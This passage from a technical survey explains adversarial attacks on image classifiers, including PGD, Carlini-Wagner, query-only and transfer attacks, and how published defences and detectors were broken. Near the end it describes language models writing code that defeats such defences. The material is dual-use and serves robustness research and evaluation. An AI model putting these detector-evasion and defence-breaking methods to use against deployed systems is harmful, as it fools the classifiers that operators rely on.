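xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The projection Π moves the perturbed input to the nearest allowed point. Under an L∞ budget, it limits the change to each pixel separately. If a pixel starts at 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 3, three upward steps take it to 123, 126 and 129, and the projection lowers the last value to 128. Under an L2 budget, the projection multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ when its L2 norm exceeds ε.

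Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the gradient sign step, starting from the original image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started from random points within the budget to find out how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

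### The smallest perturbation

Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, without setting a size limit in advance. DeepFool, an untargeted attack, treats the network as linear, calculates the shortest step to the class boundary, takes that step and repeats. In the one-variable example, it moves to 0.05, then 0.067, then 0.069, where the nearest adversarial examples begin.

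Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed a slower and more precise attack that aims for a chosen class t. A search cannot follow the condition "the network answers t" directly, because the condition is either true or false and has no slope. They replaced it with a function f that is zero or less only when the network answers t, and added it to the size of the perturbation:

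minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

If c is too small, the search hardly leaves the original image, and if it is too large, the perturbation grows more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote it as ½(tanh w + 1), which stays in that range for any w, and searched over w.

The function they settled on uses the class scores Z, as they stand before the network's last operation (the softmax) turns them into probabilities:

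f(x′) = max(highest Z(x′)ᵢ among the other classes − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

This is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two scores are equal, and from then on the search only shrinks the perturbation. A larger κ pushes the target's score above the others by a margin, which helps when the attacker wants the image to fool other networks too.

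Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 MNIST attacks with random target classes. The score difference always succeeded, with an average L2 perturbation of 3.47. The usual training loss also always succeeded, but with a larger average perturbation of 4.35. Three candidates built from probabilities succeeded only about half the time.

Probabilities work badly because they hardly change near the original image. If the correct class's score is 20 points higher than the other's in a two-class network, the other class has a probability of about 0.000000002. Halving that lead to 10 covers half the distance to the boundary but raises the probability only to 0.00005. Carlini and Wagner found that scores changed almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, while one probability-based loss was about half a million times steeper near the adversarial version than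 near the original. A value of c large enough to start such a search is therefore far too large near the adversarial version.

The choice of loss function can decide whether an attack succeeds on a given image. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on every image when the loss used score differences, but on only 88.6% of images for one network and 93.4% for the other when the loss was computed after the softmax.

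Rounding pixel values to whole numbers can undo very small perturbations, so Carlini and Wagner had to repair some images afterwards by adjusting one pixel at a time. In an extreme case, they made Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify photographs by changing only the last bit of each pixel.

### Queries instead of gradients

An attacker who can only query a model for its class scores could estimate the gradient by brightening one pixel value at a time. A single estimate would take 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Random search needs far fewer queries. SimBA (2019) picks a random direction, adds or subtracts a small step and keeps the change if it helps. Square Attack (2020) does the same with coloured squares of varying size. It is also one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test of defences described in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial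 Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022).

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) retested both alongside their own attack, RIBA, in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. RIBA draws each pixel's change from a bell curve and gradually shifts the curves towards changes that work. A small second network learns to predict how effective a perturbation will be, so most of the trial and error happens on the attacker's own computer.

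Many services return only a label. An attacker can still measure how far away the boundary is in a given direction d:

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r·d) ≠ y.

Once some point along d gives a wrong label, the attacker can repeatedly halve the interval, and eight queries locate a boundary to within 1/256 of the original interval. RayS, from 2020, searches only directions that move each pixel up or down by the same amount. It reverses the signs in half of the image, then in quarters and so on, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with DPAttack, which starts with a pattern calculated from the image's coarse and fine detail and reverses connected patches of that pattern instead of fixed blocks.

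| Attack | Model returns | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA (2019) | scores | 99.8% | 116 |
| Square Attack (2020) | scores | 100% | 67 |
| RIBA (2026) | scores | 100% | 50 |
| HopSkipJump (2020) | label | 20.5% | 150 |
| RayS (2020) | label | 89.5% | 226 |
| DPAttack (2026) | label | 97.5% | 36 |

The first three rows are Krone and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The last three are Liu and colleagues' results for an ImageNet network at ε = 0.05, with at most 1,000, so the two halves of the table are not comparable. The medians count only successful attacks, which makes a method look more efficient if it succeeds only on the easiest images, as HopSkipJump mostly did. Krone and colleagues tuned and tested RIBA on the same CIFAR-10 network. Against Inception-v3, Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries and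 RIBA 66, although RIBA did better on the hardest images.

Forcing a particular wrong answer takes many more queries, because most directions never reach the chosen class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a photograph of the target class and records whether each pixel is brighter or darker than in the original image. On ImageNet, the resulting direction reached the target class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the photograph showed another class. The attack tries many distorted copies of the photograph until one gives a usable direction, then refines that direction as RayS does. Within 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.03, compared with 51.8% for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet it succeeded on 40.2% of images, or 77.4% with 30 photographs of the target class, but only at ε = 0.2, a fifth of the brightness range, which is no longer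 a slight change.

Adversarially trained networks resist these attacks far better. GuidedRay's success rate against one such CIFAR-10 network was 5.7%. Krone and colleagues attacked another with RIBA and fooled it on 18 of 100 images. PGD, with full access to the weights, also fooled it on 18, and the fast gradient sign method fooled it on 13. With only 100 images, these rates are uncertain by several points, but they provide no evidence that keeping the weights secret protected the network.

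### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who cannot query the target can compute the perturbation on a substitute, such as a public network trained for the same task, and hope that it also fools the target. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reported an early test of this transfer between two MNIST networks, one of them adversarially trained. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial images made on the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained one.

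*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred methods under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a budget of 16/255 and, for most methods, ResNet-50 as the substitute. The table gives the share of altered images that each network misclassified. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, like ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer with a very different design.

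| Method | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Gradient sign, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Ten steps fool the substitute almost every time but transfer worse than one, because the extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. The better methods work against this overfitting. Momentum adds part of the earlier gradients to each new one, which steadies the direction:

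gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁.

OPS, the strongest method with a single substitute, combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. Attackers can also use several substitutes at once. Using four convolutional networks instead of one raised the momentum attack's success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%.

Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image in these rates, including any that the network would have got wrong without the attack. Nearly half of the methods in their comparison score between 39% and 42% on an adversarially trained network, whether weak or strong on other networks, which suggests that most of those errors are unrelated to the attack. Their perturbation budget is also twice the common 8/255. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the usual test with a single ResNet-50 substitute can overstate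 transfer, because changing the substitute can be enough to produce high rates. That paper counts only images that every network classified correctly before the attack.

Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong class, remain much harder to transfer. OPS reached 90.6% on ViT when any wrong answer counted but only 13.0% when targeted. The best targeted result on ViT among the input-transformation methods was 41.5%, after 300 steps per image.

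How well adversarial examples transfer depends on the choice of substitute, in ways that are only partly understood. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), images made on Inception-v3 fooled a vision transformer much less often than images made on the transformer fooled Inception-v3. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested adversarially trained substitutes on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that their adversarial examples transferred better than those from ordinary networks. But *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studied 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and found no clear link between a substitute's robustness and how well its examples transferred. These two findings can both be true if some adversarial training improves transfer and more of it makes little further difference.

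### One perturbation for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single small δ can change a network's answer on most natural images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) states the goal as a probability over images x drawn at random:

P(f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)) ≥ q, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

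where q is the share of images the attacker wants to affect. The algorithm starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever x + δ still gets its original label, DeepFool computes the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the boundary. The algorithm adds that change to δ, projects the result back into the budget and moves on to the next image. It makes several passes through the set.

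The original experiments changed the label on up to 93% of images, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022). A perturbation made for VGG-16 also changed at least 56% of the labels given by each of five other networks. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that about 2,000 training images were enough to change roughly 50% of labels on ImageNet. All these rates count changed labels, so they include images that the network had already misclassified before the perturbation.

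Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the boundaries around different images must have related shapes, since otherwise one direction could not cross so many of them. An attacker can compute δ beforehand and add it to new images in almost no time, and so could alter a live video feed without seeing its frames first. Printed patches, which have to work from many camera angles, rely on a similar idea.

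### Access and cost

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | weights | 1 gradient |
| PGD | weights | 1 gradient per step, often 10 to 100 steps |
| Carlini-Wagner | weights | up to 200,000 gradients |
| Score queries | class scores | tens to hundreds of queries |
| Label queries, any wrong class | labels | tens to hundreds of queries |
| Label queries, chosen class | labels and a photograph of that class | often over 1,000 queries |
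| Transfer | a substitute network | 10 to 300 gradients, no queries |
| Universal perturbation | weights or a substitute, and sample images | 1 addition |

An attacker can compute gradients in private, and computing even 200,000 of them is practical for a small network. Queries, however, may cost money, and the model's operator can record them. Sending several images at once reduces the number of requests but not the number of images. With batches of eight, RIBA needed 24 requests per CIFAR-10 photograph instead of 107, but those 24 requests contained about 190 images.

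### Why a failed attack proves little

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the network on the altered image. A failed attack shows only that one search, with particular settings, found nothing. In the one-variable example, a search with a step of 0.2 moves from 0 to 0.2, but the slope there leads back to 0, so the search alternates between the two points forever. It never succeeds because the label is correct at both points, even though adversarial examples make up almost a fifth of the allowed range from −0.3 to 0.3. Someone who could see only the labels and tested 0.3 would also get a correct answer, and might conclude that there was no boundary to find.

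Real networks that resist one attack can still be vulnerable to another. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, HopSkipJump fooled the ImageNet network on 20.5% of images and DPAttack on 97.5%, with the same budget and query limit. A developer who tried only HopSkipJump would have concluded that the network withstands attack on four images in five. One early defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then fooled networks with that defence on every image.

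Failing to find an adversarial example is more informative after many searches from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times per image, which gives good evidence that it rarely misses a much higher peak in the loss by bad luck, at least on the few images they examined. They acknowledged that isolated peaks with a much larger loss could still exist. Checking every allowed image for them is impossible because, at a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 levels, which makes up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images.

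## How defences are tested and why many failed

One successful attack refutes a defence, whereas its designers would have to rule out every possible attack to confirm it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, and that exact methods do not scale to large networks. Testers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound:

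true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried.

A weak attack leaves the bound far too high. Certificates give a lower bound, which is often far too low.

Testers can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks on each image and counting a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose a model classifies every clean image correctly and two attacks each fool it on 30% of them. With either attack alone, the measured robust accuracy is 70%. If the two attacks fool the model on entirely different images, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%, so the robust accuracy is at most 40%.

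### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, seemed to stop almost every attack until Carlini and Wagner broke it. It trains one network on the probabilities that another network assigns to the classes. During training, both networks divide their class scores by a large constant, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The division stops after training, so the scores being turned into probabilities are then many times larger.

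Large scores can stop a gradient attack from working. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the usual loss as

∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + the sum of pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ over the other classes,

where z stands for the scores, p for the probabilities and y for the correct class. If the correct class scores 0 and its only rival −200, the rival's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit number cannot be that small, so the computer stores zero, and p_y becomes exactly 1. Every term in the gradient is then zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) never leaves the original image. Dividing both scores by 100 gives 0 and −2. The label stays the same, but the rival's probability rises to 12% and the gradient returns.

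Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradient that an attacker would follow but does not remove the adversarial examples. It can happen by accident. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Under Croce and Hein's version of PGD, its accuracy was 79.7% when the attack used the ordinary loss and 41.2% when it used a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores.

### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

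In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine argued that their methods withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for gradient masking that follows directly from the design of the defence. This masking takes three forms, and attackers can get around each in a different way.

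A shattered gradient comes from an operation with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero, but at 0.7 the code jumps. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence to compute the loss, but compute the gradient as if the operation were a similar, smooth function. If the operation returns almost the same image, as JPEG compression does, they can treat it as returning exactly the same image, which gives a slope of 1. The gradients are then slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps.

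Random gradients arise when the defence changes the image or the network at random. One defence resized each image by a random amount and added a random border, so a gradient computed for one size and border could be useless for the next. An attacker can average over n random draws t₁ to tₙ instead:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · (∇ₓJ(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓJ(tₙ(x))).

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks a randomised defence by optimising the adversarial example over many random draws. Xie and colleagues, who designed the resizing defence, had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat another defence, which switches off neurons at random.

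Long computations can make gradients vanish or explode. Some defences repeatedly adjust an image to make it look more like the training data before they classify it. To compute the gradient through 50 such adjustments, the attacker has to multiply 50 slopes. If each slope is 0.5, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵, and if each is 2, it is about 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid this calculation by writing the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the adjustments leave h(z) unchanged, and searching over z. This works less well when the adjustments are imperfect. The imperfect adjustments in a defence called Defense-GAN also disturbed the adversarial images, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

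| Defence | Data | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (adjusts the image in a loop) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

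Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven methods completely and Defense-GAN partially. The two papers whose reported accuracy they could not lower both used adversarial training. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. The designers had trained the combined network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

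Testers can look for symptoms of a hidden gradient. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One gradient step does more damage than many.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some images.

The last symptom is a sure sign of a faulty test, because an attacker who may change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture into the same plain grey. The list can reveal hidden gradients but cannot rule them out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat a clean result on all five as proof of robustness, although some hidden gradients produce none of the symptoms.

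### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 the designers of nearly every new defence tested it with an adaptive attack, one built to defeat that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The table shows five of the defences on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse networks, where it was 0.01.

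| Defence | How it works | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines many networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
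| ME-Net | deletes random pixels and reconstructs them | 35% | 15% |

Some of these defences failed when testers ran the same attack more thoroughly. The designers of the diverse networks had run PGD for ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, fooled the networks on the remaining images.

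k-Winners-Take-All needed more thought, because its designers had made the network's function jump on purpose. Changing an image by a tiny amount alters which values are largest, and the scores leap. The gradient at any one point therefore indicates nothing about the points around it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps, and 100 steps along that average were enough.

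Another common mistake was to optimise the wrong loss. Even a perfect search for the highest loss can fail to find an adversarial example if a higher loss does not always bring the attack closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues therefore prefer a simple loss aimed at the part of the defence that matters most. One defence used three networks to compute its class scores from four terms, and they found that only one term made much difference.

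Randomness also weakened that same defence. It misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, depending on its random draws, so an attacker could submit the same digit until it gave a wrong answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues made a general case against randomness in 2023. Carlini's *List of Publications* summarises their argument that randomness helps an attacker who can keep trying, makes a defence harder to test, and is unnecessary for a truly effective defence.

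Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. They did report every defence they picked. Not every network's accuracy fell to zero under attack. The mixup network kept 43.9%, but it kept 42.5% without the mixup step, so nearly all of its robustness came from the underlying adversarial training.

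### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of the failures came from testing defences with badly chosen attack settings, such as too few steps or an unsuitable loss. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers don't have to choose these settings. It runs four attacks in turn, and each later attack is tried only on the images where the earlier ones failed.

| Attack | What it does |
|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size |
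| APGD with the DLR loss | the same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn |
| FAB | looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a wrong class |
| Square Attack | changes random squares and uses only the class scores |

APGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This would have worked in the earlier one-variable example, where the search jumped between 0 and 0.2 forever. Only every second jump raises the loss, so APGD would halve the step size to 0.1, return to 0.2 and reach the adversarial example at 0.1 on the next step.

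The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with the problem that made distillation look strong. In its basic form it is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If a model gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, so inflating the scores no longer hides a defence's gradient.

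All the other settings are fixed, and Croce and Hein used the same ones for every dataset. They tested 49 models from recent papers, and for 48 of them they found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% to 26.9%, whereas that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

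Using a variety of attacks was important. On one model, the first attack left accuracy at 89.5%, while the second reduced it to zero. FAB and Square Attack also failed badly on some models, but at least one of the four attacks always worked well.

AutoAttack can still miss many adversarial examples. On a network with k-Winners-Take-All, whose designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, it lowered accuracy to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one and lowered it to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues wrote an attack specifically for the defence, which left 0.16% accuracy on a similar network. They concluded that no automatic tool can test every defence thoroughly, since for any given attack somebody can build a weak defence that blocks it. Croce and Hein had recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

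RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is built around this minimum. Its organisers run AutoAttack on each model themselves, at fixed budgets, and publish the result next to the lowest accuracy that anyone has found by other means. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that act at random and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. These exclusions closely match shattered, random and vanishing gradients. The organisers admit this might exclude a good defence, but they prefer a narrow list with reliable figures. They also flag a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because a black-box attack should not do better than a white-box one.

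The leaderboard was still the most widely used standard test in 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Its figures remain upper bounds on robustness, even for models that pass every check. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It also cites work showing that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some settings.

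### Detectors

A detector is meant to identify and reject adversarial images rather than classify them correctly. The attacker then needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. This is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but an attacker who knows how the detector works can search for an image that does both.

Five of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied included a detector. One of these defences, "The Odds are Odd", adds noise to the input and measures how much the gaps between class scores change. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial images. It caught them because standard attacks leave traces. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the model misclassifies its images with unusually high confidence. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the class boundary, where a little noise changes the label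 back.

Tramèr and colleagues avoided both traces by copying the scores of an ordinary image. They chose an unaltered image x_t from another class and looked for a perturbation that minimised

‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖₂².

If the two sets of scores match, a test based on them finds nothing unusual. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images. When the attack also averaged over random noise, the detector caught none.

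A second detector rejected an image if adding noise changed the network's prediction or if reaching another class took too many gradient steps. An image deep inside the wrong class passes the first check but fails the second, while an image near the boundary does the opposite. Tramèr and colleagues made a confident adversarial image, then used binary search between it and the original to find an image that passed both checks. The attack reduced accuracy to zero without the detector rejecting any of the adversarial images.

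Detectors for sound have the same difficulty. One detector compared a speech recogniser's transcript of the first part of a recording with the beginning of its transcript of the whole recording. An attacker needed a median change of 41 units to produce a chosen false transcript without the detector and 46 units with it, on a scale of 65,536.

The most resilient of the five used adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. The designers had tested one version with an attack that raised the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes, but an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the network predicts. Correcting the attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, and a similar correction reduced another version's accuracy from 55% to 37%. Both versions also rejected 5% of ordinary images, a drawback that defences without a detector don't have.

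### Two breaks in 2024

Two defences from 2024 failed in ways that earlier work had described. Sabre, which filters an image before classifying it, appeared at IEEE S&P, one of the main computer security conferences. Its designers reported that the best attacks succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed that some of the reported results could not be right. Sabre's reported accuracy was about 93% at a budget of 0.5, even though an attacker with that budget can turn every image grey. On a set of spoken commands, its reported accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under PGD.

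The designers changed their code three times in response, and Carlini broke each release with a one-line edit.

| Release | Why the gradient misled the attack | Carlini's edit | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | an unnecessary use of BPDA replaced a good gradient with a poor one | remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | a rounding step had a slope of the wrong sign | add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
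| Fourth | the gradient pointed the wrong way, for unknown reasons | reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The second result comes from a network that Carlini trained with the designers' code, and the designers did not check his adversarial examples for the fourth release. They replied that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and that designing new attacks was outside the scope of their paper. They accepted that, in theory, adversarial examples must exist at a budget of 0.5, but said an attack would not necessarily find them.

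"Ensemble everything everywhere", by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, was a more promising defence. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. When an attacker changed a blank image to raise the score for "cat", features of a cat appeared, as they do with adversarially trained networks. But in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used only known techniques to reduce its accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

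| Attack, each row adding to the one above from PGD onwards | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

After AutoAttack, the largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing the attack on a copy of the defence that combines its layers by simple averaging. The original defence uses a complicated ranking rule, which was masking the gradient. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 images, so it could be off by several points, which is small compared with the 50-point drop.

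Zhang and colleagues also checked the designers' original attack. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found one only 60% of the time. A designer can run this check before publishing, without inventing a new attack.

The attackers also made a mistake in the first version of their paper. A bug made each stage of the attack measure its perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so some perturbations were ten times too large. Fort found the error. The corrected attack saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program checks the size of the perturbations and runs the original defence on the images.

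Randomness and long computations have since caused more errors in testing. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to add noise to a suspicious picture and then remove the noise, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. Talluri cites two studies in which its robustness collapsed once the testers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the random noise.

### Language models that break defences

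A language model might be able to break a defence if doing so mostly means applying known techniques carefully. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote all the code for an attack on AI-Guardian, a defence published at IEEE S&P that year, but Carlini identified the defence's weakness and gave GPT-4 instructions. The attack left AI-Guardian no more robust than an undefended network.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break defences unaided. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Results on the exercises were therefore a poor guide to results on real code, even for ranking the two models. These figures are for models from early 2025, and language models have since become much better at long programming tasks,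 so they probably understate what current models can do.

Automatic attackers could make testing easier and more routine, as long as everyone agrees on what counts as a successful attack. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the perturbation stays within ε and the label is wrong. Javier Rando and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, that research on large language models no longer has such a clear criterion. An attacker can send a chatbot almost any text, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful, which makes the problem harder to define, solve and test. They warned that another decade of work might bring little meaningful progress. Carlini had raised a similar worry after breaking Sabre. Its reviewers had failed to tell a robust accuracy of about 90% from zero on small, standard image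 datasets, so he doubted that the field could judge defences for complex systems already in use.

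## Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training has held up better under testing than any other defence. During training, the algorithm alters images to try to make the network misclassify them, then trains the network to give the altered images their correct labels.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

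minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner problem and the trainer the outer one. If the trainer could make the inner maximum small enough for every image, no permitted perturbation would fool the network. A low training loss does not prove this, though, because the attack may miss the maximum.

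For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

1. It starts each perturbation δ at a random point within the budget.
2. It takes N steps of PGD, each of size α, to raise the loss.
3. It computes the loss J(θ, x + δ, y) on the altered images, with their original labels.
4. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers that loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, with N = 7. The program has to attack each image again every time it comes up, because the weights have changed since the last attack.

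Step 4 treats δ as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and δ truly maximises it. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network and a seven-step attack, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

The network also has to be large. A robust class boundary must stay outside a box around each image rather than just separate the images, so it may have to bend much more than an ordinary one. Small MNIST networks that learned well from ordinary digits gave every digit the same label when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD. For CIFAR-10 they used a network with layers ten times wider than in the original design. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% under 20 steps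 of PGD.

With seven attack steps, the program computes eight gradients for each image instead of one. An attack step takes slightly less computation than a training step because it doesn't need gradients for the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

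### Sudden collapse in single-step training

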